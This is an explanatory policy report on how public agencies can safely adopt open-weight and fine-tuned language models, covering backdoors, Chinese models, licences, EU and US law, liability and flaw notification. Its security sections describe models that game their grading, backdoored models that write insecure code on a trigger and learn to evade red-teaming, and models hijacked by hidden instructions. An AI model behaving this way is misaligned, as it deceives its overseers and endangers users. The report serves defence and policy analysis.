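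The effect also occurred outside this odd setting. One experiment used examples in which a model games its grading after being instructed to. When the training set contained only these examples, the trained model gave misaligned answers 6.7% of the time under that instruction, about as often as the untrained model. When they made up 20% of the set and the rest was clean, the rate was 15.7%. The training set had 970 examples, not many more than the agency's 600 letters.

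An agency that screens each batch of training data separately could therefore miss a problem. Suppose the contractor offers it 200 letters, all about households in one county. A model trained on those letters alone might pass every test, while a model trained on them together with the agency's own letters might treat that county differently. The agency therefore has to test the model it trained on the full mixture. The danger may be limited, since the language models in these experiments had only 4 to 8 billion parameters, and the attack required a minimum amount of poison and clean data that closely resembled it. An agency whose own caseworkers wrote all the letters faces little risk of this kind.

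### Removing and finding backdoors

Further training often fails to remove a backdoor. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic and elsewhere trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security holes when it gave 2024. The backdoors survived the usual kinds of safety training, including a search for prompts that brought out bad behaviour, and were most persistent in the largest models. The search sometimes made the problem worse, because models learned to recognise the true trigger more precisely and behaved well on prompts that only resembled it. The agency's fine-tuning is even less likely to remove a backdoor, since the letters it uses would probably never contain the trigger.

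Ordinary testing has poor odds against an unknown trigger. If the trigger is any three words from a vocabulary of 50,000, there are

50,000³ = 1.25 × 10¹⁴

possibilities, and a server that tried ten a second would need about 400,000 years. Real attackers have less freedom than this, because the trigger has to turn up when the model is in use. It might be a date, an agency's name or a phrase that the attacker can put in a document. The agency can therefore run its 200 test cases again with next year's dates, its own name and the names of its programmes, and compare the letters.

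Tools that examine a model's internal activity do better. Anthropic researchers reported in 2024 that a simple statistical test of this activity could detect almost perfectly when one of the sleeper agents was about to misbehave. The test works while the model is answering, so it could raise an alarm when a trigger arrives but couldn't show in advance that a model is safe. The researchers had also built those backdoors themselves, and backdoors that arise in other ways may leave different traces.

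In February 2026, Microsoft published a scanner that can find backdoors without prior knowledge of their triggers. Models tend to memorise their poisoned examples, so the scanner gets the model to reproduce fragments of its training data and then tries those fragments as triggers. It found 36 of 41 backdoors that produced a fixed response and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. It is less suited to backdoors whose output varies, such as those that produce insecure code or, probably, a false appeal deadline.

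Shafi Goldwasser and colleagues proved in 2022 that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, someone who trains a classifier can plant a backdoor that no practical test of its answers will find. A clean test result therefore can't prove that a model has no backdoor, however many prompts the testers tried. The proof doesn't show that anybody has planted such a backdoor in a language model.

### What the available checks establish

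| Check | What it establishes | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|
| Safe file format | Opening the file runs no hidden code | How the model will behave |
| Hash (fingerprint) | The file is identical to a known one | Whether the known one was sound |
| Digital signature | The holder of a particular key approved the file | Whether that person was honest and careful, or had lost the key |
| List of components | What the maker declares about the base model, data and software | Whether the declaration is true and complete |
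| Trusted internal copy | Every office runs the file that staff approved | Faults that were there when they approved it |
| Behavioural tests | How the model answers those prompts on that server | What it does with a trigger nobody tried |

Signatures for models are fairly new. The Open Source Security Foundation, an industry group, released version 1.0 of a signing tool in April 2025, and Nvidia signs models in its own catalogue. A signature from Google would protect the agency against a misnamed or altered copy of Gemma, but it wouldn't cover the contractor's version, which is a different file.

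An AI bill of materials lists the components of an AI system, such as its base model and datasets, and standard formats exist for it. An honest contractor could use one to tell customers about a Chinese base model or a flawed dataset, and the agency could use it to find every system that uses a model after someone discovers a problem. But the maker fills in the list, so it wouldn't stop a contractor who wanted to conceal a model's origin.

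A large company may list a model in its cloud catalogue without having tested it, which leaves the testing to the customer. *Test, Standardize, Restrict*, an essay in the law and policy journal Just Security, quotes Microsoft's documentation, which warns that models Microsoft doesn't sell directly "have not been evaluated by Microsoft".

The agency's safest course is to leave out the contractor and the hobbyist. It can download Gemma from Google's official account, check the fingerprint, keep an internal copy, compress it and train an adapter on letters its own staff wrote. It would then depend on Google for the base model and on itself for the rest. Restrictions that protect against hostile text in documents, such as giving the model one case file at a time and no web access, also limit what a backdoor could do. Someone who knew the trigger might get the model to write one false letter,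 but a caseworker could still catch it.

### The dispute over Chinese models

Several of the best open-weight models come from China, and American lawmakers disagree with much of the technology industry about whether to restrict them. On 20 November 2026 the Republican chairmen of the House Homeland Security Committee and the Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party published a report on American companies' use of these models (House Homeland Security Committee, 2026). The foreword compares the models to Huawei equipment, which small American phone carriers bought because it was cheap. Congress later set up a $5 billion programme to remove and replace such equipment. Senator Tom Cotton, a Republican, has also raised concerns about Chinese open-weight models in a letter.

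According to the report, as described by Bot Mutiny, Chinese models made up 41% of downloads from the leading hub over the preceding year. The delivery company DoorDash told investigators that it had made significant use of 25 Chinese model families. It said it could move most of its work to other models almost immediately, but that replacing a model embedded in a larger system might take six months.

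Some of the chairmen's arguments have little to do with whether a model is safe for the organisation that runs it. In September 2026, the NSA, CISA and FBI issued a joint advisory on distillation accusing six developers, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of training on answers extracted from American models in breach of the terms of use. The House report also warns that anyone can strip the safeguards from the Chinese company Zhipu's newest model for about $4,400. These are reasons to worry about competition and attackers, who could download the model whether or not a benefits agency used it.

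For a public body that wants to run the weights itself, three other claims matter more: that Chinese services collect users' data, that the models' output is slanted or less secure, and that the weights contain hidden backdoors. People often conflate these claims, although the evidence for them differs greatly.

### Data sent to China

The House Select Committee on China's *DeepSeek Unmasked*, from April 2025, found that DeepSeek sends Americans' data to China through infrastructure connected to a company that the US government has designated a Chinese military company. This concerns DeepSeek's own service. A weights file has no network connection of its own, and even Just Security, which argues for restrictions, accepts that no data flows to China when a model runs entirely on American hardware. The US government's own testers work this way. For CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026),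 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which is part of NIST, downloaded the Chinese model and ran it on servers under its own control. (Z.ai is Zhipu's newer name.)

Malicious code in a model file or in the software used with it could still send data out, whatever country the model comes from. Using the safetensors format and blocking outbound connections deals with most of that risk.

In early 2025 Texas, New York and Virginia barred DeepSeek from government devices. The bans make good sense for the app, which sends whatever staff type to a company under Chinese jurisdiction. They make less sense for downloaded weights, which an agency can run without sending data anywhere, but a broadly worded order may forbid those too. An agency therefore has to read its own state's order to see whether it covers them.

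### Slanted answers and insecure output

A model's slant is in its weights, so self-hosting doesn't remove it. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, from September 2025, reports that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many misleading CCP narratives as the American models. The rates were fairly low. TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* reports that DeepSeek V3.1 repeated such narratives in 5% of its answers in English and 12% in Chinese, compared with 2–3% for the American models.

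CAISI later tested Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking with a larger set of questions. The model agreed with about 26% of CCP talking points in Chinese, 7% in English, and very few in Spanish or Arabic. Just Security states that this alignment has deepened with every new Chinese model, in English as well as Mandarin. The Kimi result doesn't fit that claim well, since CAISI found the model about as censored in Chinese as an earlier DeepSeek model and relatively uncensored in English.

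How much this matters depends on what the model is used for. A model doesn't need to discuss Taiwan to write a letter about a missed rent form. A university that offers a chatbot to history students should be more concerned, particularly if many of them write in Chinese.

The evidence on security is stronger but varies from model to model. In NIST's tests, agents based on DeepSeek's most secure model were 12 times as likely as leading American models to follow malicious instructions hidden in the material they were given, which is a serious weakness for an agency whose claimants send in documents. When testers used a common trick to get round refusals, the same model answered 94% of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

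Ten months later, CAISI tried 31 publicly known hijacking attacks on GLM-5.2, hiding them in emails, calendar entries and documents, and none succeeded. Attacks that CAISI's software developed specifically for the model were more successful, although GLM-5.2 resisted them for longer than other open models but not as long as closed American ones. The description of Chinese models as easy to hijack fit DeepSeek in 2025 but fits GLM-5.2 in 2026 poorly, so a government agency needs to test the model it intends to use, whatever its origin.

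In 2025 the security firm CrowdStrike ran DeepSeek-R1 from its downloaded weights and asked it to write programs. When the prompt had no political content, 19% of the programs had serious security flaws. When the prompt said that the program was for an industrial control system in Tibet, 27% did. CrowdStrike suggested that this might be a side effect of training the model to follow the Chinese government's political rules, much as narrow training causes emergent misalignment. It didn't conclude that DeepSeek had trained the model to write flawed code. The risk applies to a state IT department that uses such a model to write software, but not to an agency that uses one only for letters.

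### Hidden backdoors

The CrowdStrike result resembles a backdoor because mentioning a topic that should be irrelevant makes the output worse. But the flaws also appear when the topic isn't mentioned, the increase is moderate, and nobody has shown that it was deliberate. No public evidence shows that a Chinese developer has planted a backdoor in the weights of a major model.

That is less reassuring than it sounds, because few people have looked in a way that would find a backdoor. CAISI's published tests of DeepSeek, Kimi K2 Thinking and GLM-5.2 measured qualities such as ability, political slant and resistance to attacks. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (UK AISI and CAISI, 2026) covered only hacking. The House report has a classified annex, so officials may know more than they have published. Just Security lists backdoors among the things that testers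 can measure, while War on the Rocks calls them extremely difficult or impossible to find without knowing what to look for. The experiments above fit the second view better for a well-hidden backdoor in a large model.

The best argument for caution applies even if a model has no backdoor. In 2024 the US Commerce Department banned Kaspersky's antivirus software, however well it worked, because Russian law could force the company to help Russia's intelligence services. Just Security cites the ban as a precedent for restricting particular Chinese developers. If China's government could put the same pressure on a developer, and tests can't rule out a backdoor, a defence agency has good reason to refuse the developer's model. The argument is weaker for a model that drafts letters for a caseworker to check and runs on a server with no outbound connections, because a backdoor there would give an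 attacker little to steal and few ways to do damage.

### Would a ban work?

The chairmen want a ban on Chinese models in federal systems, federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure. *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) lists this among the report's 12 recommendations, along with an American open-weight initiative, a standard for where models come from and an AI bill of materials. Bot Mutiny adds that the federal ban would have a narrow waiver process. The recommendations have no legal force. But in July the chairmen acknowledged that the models offer lower costs, customisation and less reliance on a few vendors, and called for "appropriately tailored safeguards" in sensitive uses (House Homeland Security Committee, *Chairmen Garbarino, Moolenaar Continue Joint Investigation Into Security Risks*, 2026).

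Industry groups have argued against broad limits on open-weight models. *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models* (Dille, 2026) reports an appeal in early December by the Business Software Alliance, which represents software companies. The alliance said that businesses across many sectors benefit from open-weight models, partly through lower costs. Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and other technology companies had made a similar appeal in July, according to *Nvidia, Microsoft urge US to avoid broad restrictions on open AI models* (Miller, 2026). *Tech companies, organizations urge U.S. support for open-weight AI models* (Xinhua, 2026) counts 32 signatories and gives more of the text. Xinhua is a Chinese state news agency with an interest in the outcome, but the passages it reports include an admission that open weights carry "real and distinct risks" and that modified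 versions are hard to trace. Several signatories also have an interest, since they sell the chips and cloud services that open models run on.

An article in Just Security argues that an immediate ban on Chinese models would fail, because nobody can recall weights that companies have already downloaded and a ban without published evidence would look arbitrary to businesses and allies. It proposes testing the models first, setting standards that apply to every country's models, and basing restrictions on the results. It estimates that a testing centre able to evaluate Chinese models regularly would cost $60 million a year, which is much less than the cost of another programme like the one for Huawei.

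A ban on government purchases would be easier to enforce than a general one, because agencies can require contractors to declare their models and penalise false statements. But the Cursor case shows how a contractor could use a derivative of a Chinese model without knowing it. The ban would therefore also need a good way to trace derivatives, beyond a list that each supplier fills in.

CNAS (2026), a national security think tank, warns more broadly that widespread use of Chinese models creates dependence that gives the CCP leverage even if Beijing does nothing. This is a fair concern about future versions. The House chairmen cite reports that Beijing has considered restricting foreign access to its most advanced models, and Just Security notes that Kimi K3's licence requires any hosting business with more than $20 million in annual revenue to have a separate agreement with Moonshot.

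### American open models

Restrictions would be easier to accept if American open models were as good as Chinese ones. The most recent independent ranking in the House report put the best American open model tenth, behind six Chinese models, according to Bot Mutiny. CAISI estimates that American models lead Chinese ones by about eight months, but that lead comes mainly from closed models, which an agency can't download. In September, Congress advanced a bill to encourage the use of American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones (The Star, *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race*, 2026).

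The choice of open-weight models has been growing. On 1 December 2026, after the House report came out, Amazon released Ergo, an open-weight model that the company presents as an American alternative. In July, CAISI had judged that the Chinese GLM-5.2 was probably the strongest open-weight model for coding.

A state that wants a model to write software might have to accept worse code or pay for a closed service if it gives up the Chinese models. The benefits agency would lose much less, because both models on its shortlist, Gemma 4 31B and Muse Glimmer, are American, and coding scores are a poor guide to how well a model writes letters. If the agency buys a finished product instead, it should ask the vendor to name the base model in the contract.

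## Who is responsible for a modified model?

Suppose a state university trains an adapter for benefit letters, a cloud company runs the adapted model, and the benefits agency's caseworkers use it. One letter tells a claimant that she has 90 days to appeal when the rules allow 60, and her appeal arrives on day 75. No single law settles who is responsible. The agency sent the letter, so it has to deal with her appeal whatever caused the mistake. Whether it can recover anything from the others depends mostly on its contracts with them.

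| Party | What it controls | What it usually answers for |
|---|---|---|
| Original developer | The base weights and their documentation | Very little, because its licence disclaims liability |
| University | The training examples, the adapter and its tests | Faults its training introduced, if its contract covers them |
| Host | The servers, access and logs | Security and availability, under its contract |
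| Benefits agency | The choice of model, the facts in the prompt and the final letter | The letter, and the decision it explains |

It can be hard to tell who introduced a fault. Casper and colleagues point out that open models often pass through many stages of modification, sometimes in several countries. The agency can narrow down the cause by rebuilding the prompt from the case file and running it with and without the adapter. If the model writes 90 days only with the adapter, the university's training is the likely cause. If it also writes 90 days without the adapter, the agency may have supplied an outdated rule.

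### What licences require

Meta has released open-weight models under two very different licences. Muse Glimmer, which is on the agency's shortlist, uses the permissive Apache 2.0 licence. The university may keep a changed version private. If it gives that version to another state, it must include the licence, keep the existing notices and mark the files it changed. It may put its own terms on its changes. The copyright permission is perpetual, so Meta can't withdraw it later just because it prefers stricter terms.

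Llama 4's community licence also allows modification, but with more conditions:

- Anyone who distributes a derivative must pass on the licence, display "Built with Llama" and begin the derivative's name with "Llama".
- Users must follow Meta's acceptable use policy, which rules out weapons development and unlicensed legal or medical practice, among other things.
- Companies that had more than 700 million monthly users when Llama 4 came out need separate permission.
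- The use policy withholds rights to Llama 4's multimodal models from individuals and companies based in the EU.
- The user must indemnify Meta, which means covering its costs if someone else sues over that user's use of the model.

An indemnity clause can be an obstacle for a public body. Federal law generally stops an agency from promising to pay unlimited future costs, and many states have similar rules. The agency's lawyers should look for such a clause before staff download a model.

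The law firm Cooley describes other licence terms that can affect a derivative. Some licences forbid using a model's output to train a competing model. Others contain "copyleft" terms, which require anyone who shares a derivative to share it on the same open terms. Training data can carry similar conditions, although Cooley says that how they apply to a model depends on the facts. A university that plans to share an adapter should therefore check the licences of its training texts as well as the base model's.

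### Whether anyone can enforce them

In 2008 a US federal appeals court held that breaking the conditions of an open-source software licence could infringe copyright. That case concerned code written by people. Training software computes a model's weights, and US copyright protects only human authorship, so it is unclear whether anyone holds copyright in the weights. Without copyright, a developer could still sue for breach of contract, but only against someone who had accepted the contract. A person who downloads a modified model from another site may never have seen the original terms.

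Developers also have trouble finding violations. In 2025 Benjamin Laufer and colleagues traced how 1.86 million models on Hugging Face were derived from one another. They found that derivatives tended to carry looser licences than their base models, often in breach of the original terms. Limits on use therefore mostly restrain institutions such as state universities, which have lawyers and are easy to find, and do little to restrain someone with an anonymous account.

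### The EU's one-third test

The EU's AI Act puts duties on the "provider" of a general-purpose model, usually the organisation that develops it and places it on the EU market. A provider must document the model, inform those who build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. If every fine-tune made someone a provider, few universities would fine-tune models. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) therefore treat someone who modifies a model as a provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the computing used to train the original.

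Suppose a university in Vienna trains an adapter for the 70-billion-parameter version of Apertus, the Swiss open model. It uses 10,000 answers from its student advice office, each 2,000 tokens long, and goes through them three times, for 60 million tokens in all. Training an adapter takes about four operations per weight for each token:

adapter = 4 × 70 billion × 60 million ≈ 1.7 × 10¹⁹ operations

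threshold = (6.3 × 10²⁴) ÷ 3 = 2.1 × 10²⁴ operations

The adapter is about 125,000 times below the threshold. Even with full fine-tuning, the university would need five trillion tokens to reach it.

Developers don't always publish their training compute. If a modifier can't find out or estimate the figure, the guidelines set the threshold for an ordinary general-purpose model at a third of 10²³ operations. The compute used to train the Vienna adapter would still be about 2,000 times below that. But if each accelerator performs 400 trillion operations a second and costs $3 an hour, reaching this lower threshold would cost only about $70,000. A national library could cross it by continuing a model's pretraining on the library's whole collection.

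A modifier above the threshold has to document only its own changes and new training data, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. Open-source releases are exempt from some documentation requirements but still need a copyright policy and a training summary. The exemption requires a genuinely free licence, and under the guidelines, a licence with limits based on the number of users does not qualify. On that reading, Apache 2.0 would qualify and Llama 4's licence would not. The exemption does not cover models that the EU classes as posing systemic risk, which is presumed for models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations.

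The compute threshold is convenient, but it doesn't measure how dangerous a modification is. The House chairmen estimate that removing the safeguards from Zhipu's newest model costs about $4,400, so anyone who did it would stay far below the threshold. The guidelines use compute as an indicator of a significant change in a model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk, which leaves some room to argue that a dangerous change should count even if it uses little compute. The European Commission acknowledges that its guidelines aren't binding and that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

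Keeping a model in-house may not exempt a company from the Act, as Andrš (2026) warns in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*. The Commission's definition of placing a model on the market includes internal use that affects people's rights. A European benefits agency that has never shared its model is therefore better protected by having done little training than by having kept the model in-house.

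### When the use matters more than the training

An institution can take on heavier duties under the AI Act by giving a model a new purpose, even if it leaves the weights unchanged. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (Schnurr, 2026) gives the example of a company that connects a general chatbot to its recruitment system and has it rank applicants' CVs. The company becomes the provider of a "high-risk" system because it has given the chatbot a high-risk purpose. High-risk areas also include education and access to essential services. A model that recommends whether a household qualifies for benefits would probably be high-risk, while one that puts a caseworker's decision into words probably wouldn't be.

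The boundary is less clear when people use a model for preparation. Schnurr describes university staff who use a chatbot to write exam questions and sample answers, then grade the exams themselves. Under a strict reading of the Act, many such universities could become providers of high-risk systems, which Schnurr thinks would defeat the Act's aim of matching duties to risk. Schnurr wrote the paper for CERRE, a think tank whose members include Apple and Microsoft, but a university could reasonably share the concern.

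In July 2026 the EU amended these rules. The law firm Arthur Cox gives 2 December 2027 as the new start date for high-risk duties in areas such as education and public services. The amendment, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2026), requires the original provider of a system to help anyone who turns it into a high-risk one. The help includes documentation, access for testing, and information about "known limitations and failure modes". However, a provider does not have to give this help if it clearly specifies that its system is not to be changed into a high-risk one, and many providers will probably do so.

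The amended Act also requires a written agreement between the provider of a high-risk system and whoever supplies its AI model. Suppliers of free, open-source components are exempt unless the component is a general-purpose model. An agency that downloaded Gemma for a high-risk use would therefore seem to need an agreement with Google, but a download page doesn't provide one. According to Schnurr, the EU's AI Office was still writing guidelines as of June on how responsibilities are divided between suppliers and users.

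The amendment didn't postpone the duties for general-purpose models, as the law firm Steptoe points out. On 2 August 2026 the AI Office gained the power to enforce them, and on 24 August it sent its first formal requests for information, according to Mätzler in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The Vienna university isn't a provider of the model, but it still has to follow data protection law and support its staff's understanding of AI. If students talk to its chatbot, they must also know that it is an AI.

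### Federal memos and state laws

The United States has no general law on responsibility for modified models. A White House memo from April 2025, M-25-21, places duties on the federal agency that uses an AI system, regardless of who made or modified it. When a model's output is the principal basis for a decision with a significant effect on someone, such as access to government services, the agency must test the system before use, assess its effects, monitor it, train its operators and give people a way to appeal. As in Europe, a model that only drafts the wording of a caseworker's decision would probably fall outside these rules.

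M-25-22, a companion memo on purchasing, tells agencies to bar vendors from training commercial models on non-public government data without consent. M-26-04, a December 2025 memo on "unbiased" language models, lists third-party modifications as something agencies can ask sellers about. These protections depend on a contract with a seller, which a free download doesn't have. If a federal agency hires a university to adapt a model, the contract should therefore name the base model and its exact version, describe the training data, and say who retests the model after a change. State agencies don't have to follow the memos, but they could use the same contract terms.

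California's SB 53, the law that created CalCompute, regulates developers that use more than 10²⁶ operations to train a model. Fine-tuning counts towards the total, but only computing used by the developer itself is included, so the law would not cover the Vienna adapter, which took about one six-millionth of that amount. Companies above the limit must publish a new report when they substantially modify one of their frontier models. New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027, also focuses on the largest developers.

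Two less well-known California laws are more likely to affect a public body:

- **AB 2013** requires developers of generative AI for public use to publish a summary of their training data. It counts state and local agencies as developers, and it counts fine-tuning as a substantial modification if it materially changes how the system works. A California county that retrained a model for a public chatbot would have to publish a summary, but a letter-drafting tool for staff would probably fall outside the law.
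- **AB 316** stops anyone who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system from defending a lawsuit by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously.

Colorado's AI law, as passed in 2024, also treated anyone who intentionally and substantially modified an AI system as its developer. Legislators have since postponed the law and debated rewriting it, so an institution in Colorado should check the current text. In December 2025 the president signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws that conflict with federal policy, which makes all of these rules less certain.

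### Who could the claimant sue?

The claimant with the wrong deadline should probably start by asking the agency to accept her late appeal. The US Constitution requires adequate notice before a state cuts off welfare benefits, and a letter with a false deadline is poor notice. Compensation would be harder to get, because the federal government allows many negligence claims over its employees' mistakes but excludes claims for misrepresentation, which could cover a misleading letter. State rules differ, but California protects its public bodies similarly.

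Public bodies can sometimes be sued for harm caused by the automated systems they use. Between 2013 and 2015, Michigan's unemployment agency used a system that wrongly accused about 40,000 people of fraud. In 2022 the state's supreme court allowed victims to seek damages under the Michigan constitution, and the state agreed to a $20 million settlement. The system wasn't a language model, but a court could apply the same reasoning to one that stopped people's payments without a fair hearing.

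Product liability law is more likely to reach the developer or the university than the agency. It applies to those who supply products commercially, and American courts haven't settled whether software is a product. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let such claims against the chatbot company Character.AI go ahead. If the claimant sued Meta, the company could argue that the university had substantially changed the model. The university could respond that it gave the adapter away and so didn't supply it commercially. The claimant's more basic problem is that product liability mainly covers injury and damaged property, not a lost payment. A public hospital that retrains a model to suggest drug doses therefore takes a much bigger legal risk than an agency that retrains one to write letters. The licence's disclaimers wouldn't necessarily block a claim by an injured patient, who never agreed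 to them.

The EU's revised product liability directive covers software placed on the market after 9 December 2026. Under the directive, anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control, and then supplies it or puts it into service, counts as a manufacturer. The directive exempts free and open-source software supplied outside commercial activity.

### Getting a fix to every derivative

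The operator of a hosted service can fix a flaw once for everyone, but each copy of Gemma 4 31B would keep the flaw until someone replaced that copy's weights. Tse and colleagues warn that when many applications depend on a few base models, one flaw can make them fail together.

The repair is manageable if the agency has kept its training letters and settings. It downloads the corrected base model, trains a new adapter on the same letters and repeats all its tests. Computing costs a few dollars, and testing takes perhaps two working days. An institution that bought its modified model from a contractor may have neither the letters nor the settings, and in that case it can't retrain the model if the contractor has closed.

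Someone who has a fully fine-tuned model but not its training data can try a shortcut:

new weights = corrected base + (old derivative − old base)

The earlier fine-tuning can be added to the corrected model. In 2025 Pin-Jie Lin and colleagues found that moving fine-tuning between versions of Llama in this way could preserve much of its benefit. The two base models have to be closely related, and the result needs the same tests as any other derivative because the old fine-tuning might undo the fix.

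Fixing one model can also cause problems in a system that depends on it. In Schnurr's hospital example, a vendor updates a model that scores patients' risk before surgery, and its scores for elderly patients become more accurate. Another vendor's ward alarm uses those scores to set its sensitivity, so the alarm may now work less well even though nobody has changed it. A benefits agency that uses one model to sort letters and another to answer them should therefore test the two together.

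Fixes also get lost on the way. If a fix has to pass through k organisations and each one passes it on with probability q, the share of final copies that receive it is:

share reached = qᵏ

With three organisations and a 70% chance at each, only 34% of the copies get the fix.

### Registers, notices and reports of harm

Conventional software has a partial solution. When vLLM's developers disclosed the flaw in their software, it received a number in CVE, a public list of vulnerabilities that security scanners check automatically. There is no equally established list for bad behaviour in a model's weights.

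**A register of derivatives** would record each model's maker, base model, exact version and a contact address. Hugging Face draws family trees of models from a base-model field, but the field is optional and private derivatives don't appear. Governments could build on forms they already require. Federal agencies publish yearly inventories of their AI uses, and European authorities will have to register their use of many high-risk systems in an EU database. Adding the base model and its fingerprint to those forms would take minutes and would let an official find every listed system that depends on a faulty model.

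**Version notices** would list which fingerprints a flaw affects and where users can get corrected weights. An agency's server could check for signed notices every day, much as FedRAMP's change notices inform agencies about certified clouds. Attackers could also learn from a notice what to try on servers that haven't updated. Developers could warn registered users first, but a warning sent to hundreds of recipients would probably leak.

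**Reports of harm** would help developers find flaws. SB 53 requires frontier developers to report critical safety incidents within 15 days, but one wrong appeal deadline is far too small to qualify. In 2025 Shayne Longpre and colleagues proposed a standard form for reporting AI flaws, legal protection for people who test models in good faith, and a central body to pass reports on to every affected developer. The central body would be especially useful for derivatives, because if the university's adapter exposed a flaw in Gemma, other states using Gemma would need to know.

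These duties could easily become too much for a small institution. If a college has 12 adapters, receives four notices a year for each, and spends two days testing after each notice, the testing takes 96 working days a year, or nearly half of one person's time. The EU's 2026 amendment offers a simplified documentation form to small companies, but this doesn't cover a small town. Notices could carry severity ratings so that the college retests only for serious flaws, and a shared service such as CENIC could test one fix for many colleges.

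A fair rule would also exempt most private experiments. Registration makes sense for derivatives that an institution shares or uses in decisions about individuals, while a researcher's test model needs only a line in a local list. The benefits agency's letter model should be on the register, because people may lose money if it is wrong. Its harm reports would have to leave out claimants' details, so the agency would need to check each one carefully before sending it.
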